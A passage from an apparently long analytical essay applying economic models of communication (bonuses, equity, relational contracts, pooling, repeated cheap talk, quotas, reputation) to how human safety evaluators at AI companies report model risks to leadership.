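| Chance of success below 0.36 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.1 |

The manager does best by committing to continue some projects that she expects to lose money on. If she can't commit to that, the bonuses may cost so much that she prefers not to ask for warnings. Levitt and Snyder show that she can get the same result by paying the same bonuses and letting the employee decide whether to cancel. This is an argument for giving staff a right to halt work, even when their reports are too vague to write into a contract.

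The advice to let bad projects run suits commercial failures much better than dangerous models, because keeping engineers diligent does not justify releasing a model that could cause mass casualties.

A company can avoid much of this trade-off by having different people build and evaluate its models. Levitt and Snyder point out that independent auditors have no incentive to hide bad news, since they did not cause it. But an auditor who makes a mistake then has a reason to hide it. For example, an evaluator who cleared a model may be slow to report that it was dangerous all along.

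Levitt and Snyder concede that they lack systematic data and can compare their model only with anecdotes. Their analysis of effort also assumes that people work carefully for money, which may be less true of safety staff than of most employees.

### Bonuses for a clean record

Factories have run roughly the opposite policy for years. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury and illness. A worker might get $100 for a year without a reported injury. Fourteen percent of manufacturers had another type of programme, which rewarded actions such as pointing out a hazard.

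Paying workers for low reported injury rates would correct the reports of those who tend to exaggerate, as in Krishna and Morgan's contract. But it gives workers who would otherwise report honestly a reason to leave injuries out. Experts and industry officials told GAO that such programmes may discourage reporting.

The research GAO found doesn't confirm this. Only two of the six studies on the effects of incentive programmes looked at whether the programmes changed reporting, and neither found a relationship. Two studies are limited evidence, and the effect is hard to detect because unreported injuries don't appear in the employer's records. A fall in reported injuries could mean that the factory became safer or that workers reported a smaller share of their injuries.

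The BP refinery in Texas City shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of bonuses on reporting. Workers there earned bonuses for low injury rates before an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. That fear could have kept them quiet even without the bonuses. Punishment is also more common than bonuses among manufacturers. GAO estimated that almost 70% of them disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour and 56% tested workers for drugs or alcohol after incidents.

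The US workplace safety regulator does not ban these bonuses outright, but it excludes companies that use them from a programme that exempts good performers from routine inspections. That seems sensible, since the bonuses can do harm even if their effect is small. An AI company that paid its evaluators for quarters without a serious finding would be taking the same risk with less chance of noticing the result, because an injured worker at least knows that he is injured.

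International standards written after the 2008 financial crisis tell banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the business units they oversee. This removes one reason for staff to play risks down. But it doesn't tie their pay to the accuracy of their reports, so a risk officer still loses no pay under this rule for giving an unsupported opinion.

### What equity rewards

For many staff at AI companies, equity is their largest stake, and they lose money when precaution lowers its value. If each unit of precaution lowers the value of an evaluator's shares by e, she wants e/2 less precaution. An evaluator whose bias toward precaution would otherwise be 0.1 agrees with leadership when e is 0.2. If e rises to 0.4, she wants less precaution than leadership does and starts to understate risks.

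Some equity could therefore improve reports from staff who lean towards caution, but too much could make them worse. The calculation assumes that leadership's preferences stay the same, but executives usually own shares too. If everyone's equity pushes them towards an early release, reports may become more honest while the company takes fewer precautions.

Public offerings make the question more urgent. In September 2026, the Irish Times carried a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public within the next year. Some of their staff were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. A delay just before an offering could cost shareholders a lot, whereas harm from a hasty release might appear only after they had sold. Staff who must hold their shares for years have more reason to report a danger that would surface later.

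Warnings from staff with a lot of equity should carry more weight with executives, because these staff lose money if leadership listens. But executives can't interpret this sacrifice as exactly as the price in the model, because they don't know how much each person values the money or being known as someone who spoke up.

Resigning in protest is a larger sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Staff at several companies then pressed their executives for a pause. Someone who gives up a job over a danger probably believes the danger is real, but the size of the sacrifice is a poor guide to how severe the danger is. The sacrifice is about the same whether the severity is 0.7 or 0.95, and it depends on how easily the person can find other work. The company also loses someone who could have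 reported the next problem.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would remove the provision. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the terms were mutual.

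The agreements did not directly penalise reports made inside the company, but they could still have affected them. An employee who expects leadership to ignore her has more leverage if she can leave and speak freely, and a threat to her vested equity weakens that leverage before she has said anything. Unlike a stake she chooses to put behind a particular warning, the penalty would have been the same for a minor complaint as for a grave one, so leadership could have learned little about how serious the danger was from her willingness to accept it.

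## When is it better for staff to reveal only part of what they know?

Payments between staff and leadership can make exact reports believable at no average cost to either side. But leadership still chooses how to respond to a report, and its response may hurt staff more than it helps leadership. Kolotilin and Li work out when the two sides would do better, taken together, by agreeing in advance that staff will leave something out.

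### What the two sides can promise each other

In their model, the same staff and the same leadership deal with one risk after another. Each round has five steps:

1. Either side may pay the other.
2. Staff observe the severity and send a report.
3. Either side may pay the other again.
4. Leadership chooses the level of precaution.
5. Either side may make a last payment.

No formal contract obliges anyone to pay, so staff and leadership rely on what economists call a relational contract, an informal agreement that people keep only because they value the continuing relationship. Both sides see the report, the payments and the decision, but only staff ever see how severe the concern is, and leadership never finds out how well its decision turned out.

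It is easy to get staff to keep their side of the agreement. Extra precaution is worth more to them when the risk they have found is more serious, so fees like the one for ticking "high" can get them to report honestly which interval of the severity scale the risk falls in, however narrow the intervals are. If staff send a report that the agreement doesn't cover, leadership treats it as the grade with the lowest fee, so staff gain nothing by sending it. The only rules that can't work are those that give a more serious risk less precaution than a milder one.

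Leadership's side is harder to secure. It has read the report and received the payment, and it can now choose whatever precaution it likes. All that holds it to the agreed decision is the value of future dealings with staff. Kolotilin and Li call the distance that this value can move leadership from its own preferred decision the leeway, ℓ. With quadratic losses,

ℓ = √(2L/λ)

where λ is the weight of leadership's losses in the joint total and L is what the two sides would lose if the relationship broke down. (The paper prints the formula without the 2, but the payoffs it states require it.) L in turn equals δ/(1 − δ) times the amount by which cooperation beats breakdown in each round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that both sides give to the next round relative to this one.

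A severity is high-conflict if the decision that is best for staff and leadership together is more than ℓ away from the one leadership prefers. At those severities, leadership moves toward the jointly best decision only as far as the leeway ℓ allows.

### A case where vagueness pays

In the running example, staff want the same amount of extra precaution at every severity. Suppose instead that they want heavy precautions on any new model, and test results change how much they want only a little. They prefer 0.8 + 0.2θ, while leadership still prefers θ. Staff and leadership then agree about the worst possible risk and disagree most about harmless ones.

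Suppose staff's losses have a weight of 3/4 and leadership's have a weight of 1/4. The jointly best decision is then 0.6 + 0.4θ, and the joint payoff from a decision d is (0.6 + 0.4θ)d − d²/2. With a leeway of 0.3, conflict is high when severity is below 0.5. For example, if staff report a severity of 0.1, the jointly best precaution is 0.64, but leadership will go no higher than 0.40.

If staff say only "below 0.5" whenever that is true, leadership takes the average severity to be 0.25, adds its leeway and chooses 0.55. That is an improvement for the mildest risks. Under the best rule, staff give the same report for every severity below about 0.80.

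| Rule | Precaution at θ = 0.1 | At θ = 0.75 | At θ = 0.9 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.3192 |
| Pool below 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.3202 |
| Pool below 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.3218 |
| Pool everything | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.3200 |
| Jointly best decision every time | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.3267 |

Pooling severities between 0.5 and 0.80 helps overall, even though leadership would have made the jointly best decision on them if staff had told it the truth. Including them raises the pool's average from 0.25 to 0.40, which lifts leadership's decision for every risk in the pool from 0.55 to 0.70, closer to the 0.76 that would suit the pool best. The pool should grow until this gain no longer outweighs the damage to decisions at its upper edge. Kolotilin and Li call the result over-pooling and prove that it occurs whenever pooling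 helps and only some severities are high-conflict.

Staff in this example hide how mild a risk is. They report its exact severity only when it is above 0.80, and pay about 0.025 to be believed. Below that, they pay nothing and let leadership assume a risk that is often worse than the one they found. Without payments, staff could not credibly tell leadership anything, because they want so much precaution that they would always choose the most alarming words.

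The gain from revealing only part is small and goes entirely to staff. Full revelation falls 0.0075 short of the ideal, and the best rule recovers about a third of that. If we count only the effects of decisions, on average staff gain 0.0095 per report and leadership loses 0.0069, because it now responds to most risks without knowing how serious they are. Staff would have to pay leadership at least 0.0069 more per report for permission to be vague.

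### The "twice as steep" test

Kolotilin and Li prove that, with quadratic losses, some pooling is better than full revelation if and only if two conditions both hold. High-conflict severities must exist, and leadership's preferred decision must rise with severity more than twice as steeply as the jointly best decision.

To see where the "twice" comes from, suppose every severity is high-conflict and leadership always wants too little precaution. Leadership then chooses its preferred decision plus the leeway, whatever staff tell it. Vaguer reports can't change the average decision, because leadership's beliefs are right on average. They only change how strongly decisions vary with severity. Under complete pooling decisions don't vary, and under full revelation they vary as steeply as leadership likes. Pooling is better if the jointly best slope is closer to zero than to leadership's slope,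 which means leadership's slope is more than twice the jointly best one. In the example, leadership's slope is 1 and the jointly best slope is 0.4, so pooling is better.

*On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) explains the same choice through the curvature of the joint payoff. Suppose severity is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. If staff reveal which is true, the joint payoff averages 0.211. If they pool the two, without saying which is true, leadership acts as if severity were 0.2 and the joint payoff is 0.215. For severities of 0.6 and 1, revealing is better, giving 0.426 compared with 0.423 from pooling. Pooling helps only where the joint payoff curves downwards, which it does when conflict is high. When conflict is low, the joint payoff curves upwards and revealing is better.

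Conflict can also be high at both ends of the scale. For example, staff might favour moderate restrictions whatever they find, preferring 0.4 + 0.2θ. They then want more precaution than leadership for mild risks and less for grave ones. With the same weights and a leeway of 0.15, the best rule groups all severities below 0.40 into one grade and all those above 0.60 into another, and reveals exact severities only in between. As leeway shrinks further, the middle band disappears, leaving two grades and eventually one.

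The result changes if leadership reacts weakly to evidence. Suppose leadership wants a precaution of only 0.2θ, while staff want θ. With the weights and leeway of the main example, conflict is high when severity is above 0.5. At a severity of 0.9, the jointly best precaution is 0.72, but leadership will go only to 0.48. Staff would make things worse by blurring the difference between bad and very bad. Full revelation falls 0.0075 short of the joint ideal, while pooling the upper half of the scale falls 0.0090 short. Leadership already varies its decisions too little, and vague reports would make it vary them even less.

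Kolotilin and Li illustrate the difference with a lobbyist and a film studio. A politician who follows the voters reacts strongly to news about public opinion, so a lobbyist who wants deregulation whatever voters think should say nothing when deregulation is most unpopular. A director who cares little about profit hardly reacts to box-office forecasts, so the studio should always share them in full.

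Full revelation is also best when the bias is constant, because leadership's preferred decision and the jointly best one then rise at the same rate. So the evaluator with a bias of 0.1, who couldn't report exactly without payments, should do so once she and leadership can pay each other, and would remain vague only if they didn't trust each other enough.

### Why patience brings more disclosure

The more both sides value the future, the more leadership stands to lose by breaking the agreement. Leeway therefore grows, leadership moves closer to the jointly best decision at more levels of severity, and staff have less reason to withhold information.

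The following figures use the main example and assume that any breach ends cooperation for good. After a breach, payments stop, staff's reports convey no information, and leadership always chooses 0.5.

| Discount factor (δ) | Leeway (ℓ) | Conflict is high below | Best rule pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.67 | everything |
| 0.19 | 0.3 | 0.50 | below 0.80 |
| 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.33 | below 0.53 |
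| 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.17 | below 0.27 |
| 0.47 or more | 0.6 or more | nowhere | nothing |

If a round lasts a few months, from one release to the next, a discount factor below 0.47 means that people care less than half as much about the next release as about this one. That could happen if they expect the team to be broken up before then. Most people can expect to work together for longer, and for them this example gives no reason to be vague. Those who would gain from vagueness would also struggle to arrange it, because they would have to trust each other to keep an elaborate informal bargain.

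The punishments Kolotilin and Li use are harsher and last a single round. With them, a discount factor of about 0.05 would be enough to make full revelation best, but leadership would have to threaten staff with a level of precautions below zero, which makes no sense on this scale.

### How outside information can do harm

If an outside laboratory starts publishing the exact severity of every model and leeway stays the same, the joint payoff in the main example falls from 0.322 to 0.319, because staff can no longer pool different severities into one report.

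Kolotilin and Li find that public information has another drawback, even when pooling has no value. Staff can punish leadership for a breach by telling it nothing for a round, but this hurts less if leadership can get the results elsewhere. Leadership's punishment of staff is also weaker, because staff no longer have to pay to be believed. Weaker punishments on both sides can reduce leeway. Kolotilin and Li prove that, under a technical condition on how leadership punishes staff, more public information never raises the best joint payoff and can lower it. They take this as an argument for separating information from control. Letting staff make the decision may also weaken the relationship, and a go-between who filters reports can't improve it, because staff already control what they release.

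Cancelling outside testing because of this result would be a mistake. In the model, staff know the severity exactly and payments already make their reports credible, so leadership has nothing to learn from a second source. In practice, evaluators miss things, and where the two sides can't pay each other, independent results may give leadership information that staff could not have reported credibly.

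*Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022) describes another way openness can reduce information. A lobbyist decides how much evidence to give a politician who wants a good reputation. If the public can see how decisions turn out, the politician has to be right to look good, so she can be persuaded with less evidence. The lobbyist then supplies less, which leaves the public worse off if it knows what the lobbyist wants, though the same openness may help if it doesn't. An executive who will be judged on results might similarly accept a report with little evidence from a safety team whose leanings everyone knows.

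### Does an AI company meet the conditions?

An AI company might pass the test about slopes if an executive with a launch date wants almost no precaution for a harmless model and a complete stop for a catastrophic one, while a cautious safety team wants strict controls on both. But passing also depends on leadership's weight in the jointly best decision, which is a weighted average of what the two sides want. If that weight is a half or more, the average always rises at least half as steeply as leadership's own preference, so pooling can never help. At a weight of a quarter, pooling can help only if leadership reacts more than three times as steeply as staff.

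These weights measure how much each side would give up to get the decision it wants. A month's delay to a major release may well cost a company more than its safety team's annual budget, so leadership's weight is probably far above a half. Staff who feel a possible catastrophe as their own loss could in principle have the greater weight, but they could hardly pay that much. At most companies, then, full revelation is the better policy even under this model.

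Payments are hard to arrange even if the weights are right. A company can move budget and engineers in both directions, but few safety teams have agreed how much to move for each grade of warning. If staff can support their reports only by wasting something, such as weeks spent defending them in meetings, there is a different argument for pooling. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that when people have to earn each distinction through wasteful effort, an exact scale is too fine at the bottom. Merging the lowest few grades saves effort for everyone above them and loses little information, since those grades are nearly alike. In the running example, with a bias of 0.1, a single report that takes no wasted effort and covers all severities below 0.1 would save staff an average of 0.0078 in destroyed value, while the two sides would lose 0.0002 through worse decisions. This argument easily justifies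 a "nothing of concern" category, but not one that runs up to 0.80.

The argument also assumes that leadership responds perfectly to vague reports. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) analyses a sender who commits in advance to what she will disclose to a receiver who isn't fully rational. The best rule still groups some cases under the same vague report and reveals others, but it groups fewer than it would for a fully rational receiver. Staff therefore have a reason to be more exact when executives read reports in a hurry.

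Kolotilin and Li point out that their pooling result still holds if both sides learn the true severity at the end of each round, as a company might after an incident. Whether staff can see what leadership decides matters more than whether leadership ever learns the severity. If staff can't see the decisions and leadership never learns the severity, leadership does what it prefers. Staff can usually see whether a model ships, but they may not see how many of the promised safeguards ship with it.

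"Best" here means best for staff and leadership together, which leaves out the people a dangerous model would harm. In the main example, pooling raises average precaution slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75, but moves precaution to the wrong cases. Compared with full revelation, risks below 0.40 get more precaution and risks between 0.40 and 0.80 get less. At a risk of 0.75, precaution drops from 0.90 to 0.70. An outsider who cares mainly about serious accidents would not accept that exchange. A gain for staff and leadership therefore doesn't show that the public gains, unless staff's preferences happen to represent the public's.

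The threat that supports the agreement is just as hard to accept. Staff punish a breach by withholding everything they know for a round, and they might find something catastrophic in that round. Conscientious evaluators would speak up anyway, and leadership knows it, so the threat gives staff no leeway, however much both sides value the future. Kivinen and Kuzmics raise a related doubt about long relationships between an adviser and a decision-maker who has no other source. Since the two can talk freely, they can also agree to drop a punishment that hurts them both. Once Kivinen and Kuzmics allow for this, the decision-maker can no longer get close to the best result that repeated dealings would otherwise support.

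Finally, the theoretical model draws each severity independently, so details that staff leave out of one report would not help leadership judge later cases. But AI models come in series, and earlier severities can reveal a trend. Suppose three successive AI models have severities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Under the best rule, staff report "below 0.80" each time, and leadership imposes the same precaution of 0.70 on all three. Leadership would learn that the risk had been rising only when a fourth model reached 0.80, after it had already planned that model's safeguards and release date.

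## Does a continuing relationship keep reports honest?

Most safety teams can't pay leadership to believe them, but they do expect to report again. A team that leadership no longer believes loses most of its influence. The risk of losing that influence can keep today's report honest if staff care enough about future decisions and leadership has a good chance of finding out when they lie.

### What a lie gains and what it costs

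Suppose leadership believes every report until it catches staff in a lie, then permanently ignores their reports. Economists call this a trigger strategy. An evaluator with a bias of 0.1 who has found a severity of 0.6 gains 0.01 by reporting 0.7, the most she could gain from any lie.

Once leadership stops listening, her average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.093, so the lie costs her 0.083 in every later round. A loss in the next round counts δ, a loss in the round after that counts δ², and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

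0.01 ≤ 0.083 × δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least about 0.11, which means staff would still tell the truth even if they cared only about 11% as much about the next release as about this one.

The calculation assumes that leadership always learns the true severity before the next report. If leadership can check only one report in twenty against what happened, the expected loss from a lie is a twentieth as large, and δ must be at least about 0.71. In general, if leadership checks a share p of reports, δ must be at least 12b²/(12b² + p).

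| Bias (b) | Every report checked | One in five | One in twenty | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Leadership can check reports before an accident happens by having someone else repeat some of the evaluations. If it checks one in five, it can rely on honest reports from much less patient staff than if it checks one in twenty.

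Delay makes honesty harder to sustain even if the truth always comes out. Suppose leadership learns the true severity four releases after the report. An evaluator who has lied once knows that punishment is coming anyway, so she may as well lie in the next three reports too. The discount factor needed to keep her honest rises from 0.11 to 0.57.

Whether the threat to stop listening works also depends on what staff want. In the running example, they want precaution to match the risk, plus a little extra, so they are worse off when leadership decides without their reports. Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, consider a sender who wants as much as possible regardless of the truth. They prove that if the sender values each further unit no more than the last, the threat can't sustain full honesty at any discount factor. Once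 leadership stops listening, it chooses the average precaution. Staff who always want more precaution like that at least as well as precautions that vary around the same average, so they lose nothing when communication ends.

### Would leadership really stop listening?

A rule that permanently ends the relationship after one apparent lie also punishes honest people. If one honest report in 200 looks like a lie, perhaps because of a bug in the test environment, a relationship between people who never lie has only a 61% chance of lasting 100 rounds.

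But the more basic problem is that the two sides can agree to drop a punishment that hurts them both. When leadership ignores the evaluator, each side loses 0.083 a round, so she can expect leadership to forgive her.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore study agreements that survive renegotiation. They rule out any agreement under which both sides could do better at some point by switching to another part of the same agreement, for example by skipping a punishment and returning to normal. A punishment for staff is then credible only if leadership does at least as well during it as before.

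A continuing relationship cannot keep reports honest if leadership always gets exactly what it wants. Leadership gets that result only by hearing the truth and acting on it fully, and staff gain by lying when it does so. The same problem rules out results very close to leadership's best, however patient the two sides are, so leadership has to concede something to staff in normal times.

In the running example, leadership chooses θ + λb under their most efficient agreements, where λ is the share of the disagreement it concedes. With a bias b of 0.1, their equations give a λ between about 0.31 and 0.5. If staff report 0.6, leadership then chooses a precaution between 0.631 and 0.65, while it prefers 0.6 and staff prefer 0.7.

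At the lower end of that range, leadership punishes a lie by capping its precautions at about 0.86 for a while. It follows reports below the cap exactly, without the usual concession, so punishing staff leaves it no worse off than making the concession did. Staff's average loss rises from 0.005 to 0.013 if they keep telling the truth. If leadership breaks the agreement, staff combine the milder risks into one report for a while, and leadership has to choose the precautions staff prefer.

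This limit on what leadership can achieve is fairly mild. When leadership concedes 0.031 on each decision, it loses an average of 0.001, compared with 0.031 under the best one-off report. Kivinen and Kuzmics find that even when staff are enormously biased, leadership's loss need not exceed about 0.017, a fifth of its loss with no information.

These figures apply to people who value the future almost as much as the present and who learn the true severity after every round. The punishment is also an unpleasant one for a safety system to rely on, because a cap of 0.86 affects only the most dangerous models. Leadership would be disciplining its staff by under-protecting everyone else when protection matters most.

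### Why pairs often fail to reach honest play

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people come to report honestly in a lasting relationship. In each round, the sender learned whether an investment was good or bad, each equally likely, and recommended investing or not. The receiver then invested fully, partially or not at all. Receivers did best by investing fully when the investment was good and not at all when it was bad, and partial investment was the safe choice. Senders always wanted more investment, because they earned 1 from full investment, a third from partial and nothing from none. Each subject played 15 repeated games with a discount factor of 0.75.

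The obvious honest arrangement, in which the receiver invests fully after good news and not at all after bad news, doesn't work with these payoffs. An honest sender averages 1/2 per round, while a sender whom nobody believes gets partial investment and averages 1/3. By lying about a bad investment, the sender gains 1 immediately and loses 1/6 in each later round. At this discount factor, those later losses total only 1/2.

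The sender does have a reason to stay honest if the receiver shares the gains by investing partially even after bad news. An honest sender then averages 2/3 per round. A sender who lies gains 2/3 but loses 1/3 in each later round, for a total loss of 1. Wilson and Vespa call the sender's extra payoff from this arrangement an information rent.

Most pairs never reached that outcome. In the last eight games, senders reported bad states honestly only 26% of the time, and receivers invested fully in just 28% of good states. Over all fifteen games, fixed partners reported bad states honestly about 32% of the time and strangers about 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cai and Wang had found more honesty between strangers than theory predicts, but that excess mostly disappeared here, even though theory gives people more reason to be honest in this setting.

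A likely reason is that receivers tried to keep the whole gain from honest reports, which left senders little reason to keep making them. When a sender with a fixed partner admitted that the state was bad, the receiver invested nothing 56% of the time and partially only 39% of the time. In games that opened with a bad state, senders who admitted it earned about 4% less over the game than those who lied.

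Receivers' mistrust of what senders were doing doesn't explain much of the failure. In a version where Wilson and Vespa showed receivers, after each round, what the sender would have said in the other state, honest reports of bad states rose only from 26% to 32%.

Letting partners chat made far more difference. Senders then reported bad states honestly 80% of the time. Receivers invested partially after bad news 73% of the time and fully in 86% of good states. Two people read the transcripts independently. Where they agreed, 77% of the chats mentioned the sharing arrangement and 7% mentioned the arrangement that gives receivers the whole gain. Only 7% of the chats about sharing clearly mentioned punishment. Games in which partners mentioned sharing were about 50 percentage points more likely to end with full investment in every good state, though partners who raised it may have been more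 cooperative to begin with.

For a safety team that wants more precaution, a harmless model is the equivalent of the bad state. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is safe and leadership responds by dropping every safeguard she asked for. She learns to find something worrying next time. Leadership would probably get more honest reassurances if it agreed beforehand to keep some safeguards however reassuring the report is. The subjects' chats suggest that this agreement matters more than specifying the consequences of lying.

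### When nobody ever learns the truth

The threat to stop listening works only if leadership can detect lies, and it may never find out how severe a risk was. But it can still count how often staff report extreme danger. If they have called nine of the last ten models extremely dangerous, leadership has reason to suspect the reports even if it can't say which were false.

To see how counting helps, suppose staff evaluate ten models at once and can only rank them from mildest to most severe. Leadership's best response is to give the mildest a precaution of 1/11, the next 2/11, and so on up to 10/11. Since the ten precautions are fixed, staff can only decide which model gets which. If they swap two models, the milder one gets more precaution than the riskier one, which is bad for both staff and leadership. Staff's bias doesn't affect which ranking they prefer, so they rank the models honestly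 however large that bias is.

Leadership's average loss from ranking n models this way is 1/(6(n + 1)). For ten models that is 0.015, half its loss from separate two-grade reports at a bias of 0.1. Neither side has to trust the other, and leadership doesn't need to know the bias.

Models rarely arrive ten at a time, so a company would have to use quotas instead, which limit how often staff may send each grade over a period. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows what quotas can achieve when the sender never sees the decisions and the receiver never learns the truth. Its construction, which follows earlier work by Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) and others, divides time into long blocks and gives each message a quota. The receiver responds normally to a message until its quota runs out, then treats it as if it were another message with some quota left. The sender can still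 lie, but only in ways that leave the overall mix of messages unchanged.

If severity carries over from one model to the next, leadership can also check whether successive reports fit together. In one of Jain's examples, a receiver who checks that every second message repeats the one before it averages a payoff of 2.33 per round, compared with at most 2 if he uses only the quotas.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, compare quotas to a mandatory grading curve. They derive a limit on how far decisions can go wrong when the number of decisions is finite, and prove that no scheme without payments can guarantee a better limit. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) puts the quota on the receiver's decisions instead of the sender's messages, and shows that such rules remain optimal when the receiver is unsure what the sender wants. This is an advantage over the fees and bonuses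 discussed earlier, which can backfire if leadership is wrong about which way staff lean.

### When serious risks come together

A quota on the highest alarm works badly when the number of serious risks varies. Suppose a model deserves the highest alarm if its severity is above 0.8. On average, one model in five does, so leadership allows two such alarms in every ten reports. Even if the severities are independent, three or more of the ten models will deserve the highest alarm about a third of the time. On average, 24% of the models that deserve it won't get it. With a quota of 20 alarms per 100 reports, that share falls to about 8%.

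Longer periods help much less if dangers cluster. Suppose the ten models share a base model, and one base model in five makes all ten severe while the others make none severe. The average is still two severe models in ten. But with a bad base model, staff run out of alarms after the second report, and leadership treats the other eight models as milder than they are. If the base model is harmless, staff can still raise two alarms that aren't warranted.

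Ranking fails in the same way. If all ten models have severities above 0.8, the mildest of them still gets a precaution of 0.09.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) warn in *Linking Mechanisms*, an earlier version of their paper, that setting the right quota requires precise knowledge of the environment. Jain allows for dangers that persist until some shock changes them, but each block must then be long enough for good and bad spells to average out. At four major releases a year, a block of 100 reports would take 25 years. Quotas make more sense for frequent, minor judgements, such as sorting weekly incident reports, than for decisions about releasing a new model.

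Quotas also bring back the problem of hollow threats. When an evaluator sends an alarm beyond her quota, leadership may well believe her, but the rule requires it to act as if she had said something else. Jain acknowledges that the receiver may then have to act against his own judgement. He notes that Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) use a stricter standard of rational behaviour. They find that repetition without feedback does not help a sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth. For catastrophic risks, leadership should break the quota, and staff who foresee this will not treat the quota as a limit.

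### How far an AI company meets the conditions

Feedback on severe risks is rare and hard to interpret. If an evaluator reports a 10% chance of serious harm when she believes it is 5%, leadership would need well over a hundred comparable cases to tell the difference from outcomes alone. An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 can show that a model had a particular capability, but most reports are never tested this way.

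Leadership is also more likely to find out that staff understated a danger than that they exaggerated it. If staff exaggerate and leadership takes extra precautions, nothing goes wrong, and nobody learns whether the precautions were needed. If staff understate the danger and the company releases the model, users may discover the problem within days. A continuing relationship therefore does more to discourage understatement than exaggeration. If leadership can check only one exaggeration in a hundred, staff with a bias of 0.1 need a discount factor of at least 0.92 to stay honest.

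Reorganisations lower the discount factor directly, because staff give less weight to a working relationship that may not continue. Suppose staff give the next release a weight of 0.95 if they will still be reporting to the same leaders by then. A 30% chance that they won't be lowers the discount factor to 0.67, below the 0.71 needed for honest reporting when one report in twenty is checked. Staff who believe reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes, could easily put the chance above 30%.

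A planned departure can leave earlier reports honest if the evaluator's bias is small. With a bias of 0.1, her last report can be no more informative than a two-grade form, because she has no future to protect when she writes it. But that form is still worth 0.052 more to her than having leadership ignore her. The prospect of losing it can keep the report before it honest, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier report, provided leadership checks each one in time. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the last report is worthless whatever she has done before. She then has nothing to lose by lying in the report before it, and the same is true of each earlier report, back to the first.

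Honest reporting can survive turnover among leaders if their successors can read the record. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a lasting sender who advises a series of receivers, each of whom makes a single decision after seeing all past recommendations and outcomes. If the receivers know how much the sender dislikes lying, he can do no better in the long run than by always telling the truth. The result changes when they are unsure what kind of adviser he is. But a leader who makes one decision and moves on has no reason to honour a predecessor's concessions, so new leaders might be able to check old reports but drop the concessions that made staff willing to write honest ones.

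All these calculations treat every round as equally important. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one report in twenty checked, the expected future loss from a lie is 0.0375, which is more than the 0.01 it gains. But if a decision matters four times as much to staff as an ordinary one, lying about it gains 0.04, which is more than the expected loss. Even if leadership checked every report, a decision 75 times as important as usual would tempt staff to lie. A decision about a model that staff believe could kill many people might well be that important to them. For such a decision, leadership would do better to have a second team repeat the tests before the release than to rely on what staff stand to lose afterwards.

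## When does reputation encourage candour, and when does it suppress it?

Leadership stops trusting a team it has caught lying. It may also use an evaluator's record to judge how honest she is, whether she shares its goals, and how good her judgement is. She has reason to care about these opinions because they affect her career and whether anyone listens to her next warning. Wanting to look honest usually improves her reports, but wanting to look loyal or accurate can make her withhold a warning that leadership would want to hear.

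### A record of honesty

Sobel (1985) studied an adviser whose audience doesn't know whether he is on its side. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises this work as finding that an adviser whose interests oppose the audience's sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. He gains most from lying when the stakes are highest, so he may give sound advice for years and then use the trust he has built to get away with one large lie.

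Suppose leadership thinks there is an 80% chance that a tester is honest and a 20% chance that he wants every model released, however dangerous. He reports accurately on three minor products. If a dishonest tester would have lied about each of them half the time, leadership can raise its estimate that he is honest to 97%. But if a dishonest tester would have told the truth about all three to save his reputation for a more important occasion, the estimate should stay at 80%. Leadership learns more from his reports on occasions when a dishonest tester would have gained by lying.

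Pei shows that an adviser who doesn't mind lying can gain a lot by lying repeatedly if leaders are unsure how much he minds it. Suppose 30% of models deserve release and the adviser wants every model released. If leaders know how much he minds lying, he can get at most 30% released, the same as he would by being honest. If they think he might mind a lie 80% as much as he values a release, an adviser who doesn't mind lying at all can get up to 56% released. He lies, tells the truth for a while to rebuild trust, and lies again. At 56%, at least 26 of every 100 models are released by mistake.

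Honest people can't always profit from their honesty. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that announces what it will do before each customer decides whether to trust it. If customers believe that promises of high quality come mainly from frauds, an honest firm may promise only low quality, deliver it, and earn nothing from keeping its word.

The firm can escape this trap if customers know that it occasionally has no choice about quality. An honest firm that can make only high quality has to promise it, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of fraud, and a patient firm earns their trust by keeping its word. In one example, costs favour high quality 60% of the time, and the firm can make only high quality 1% of the time and only low quality another 1%. A patient firm is then sure of a payoff of about 0.57 per round, compared with 0 in the trap and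 0.6 if customers always trusted it.

### Looking like an alarmist

Morris studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants and still has a reason to lie. The decision-maker knows that some advisers would recommend the same thing whatever the evidence. At an AI company, for example, leadership might suspect that some safety staff would call any model dangerous.

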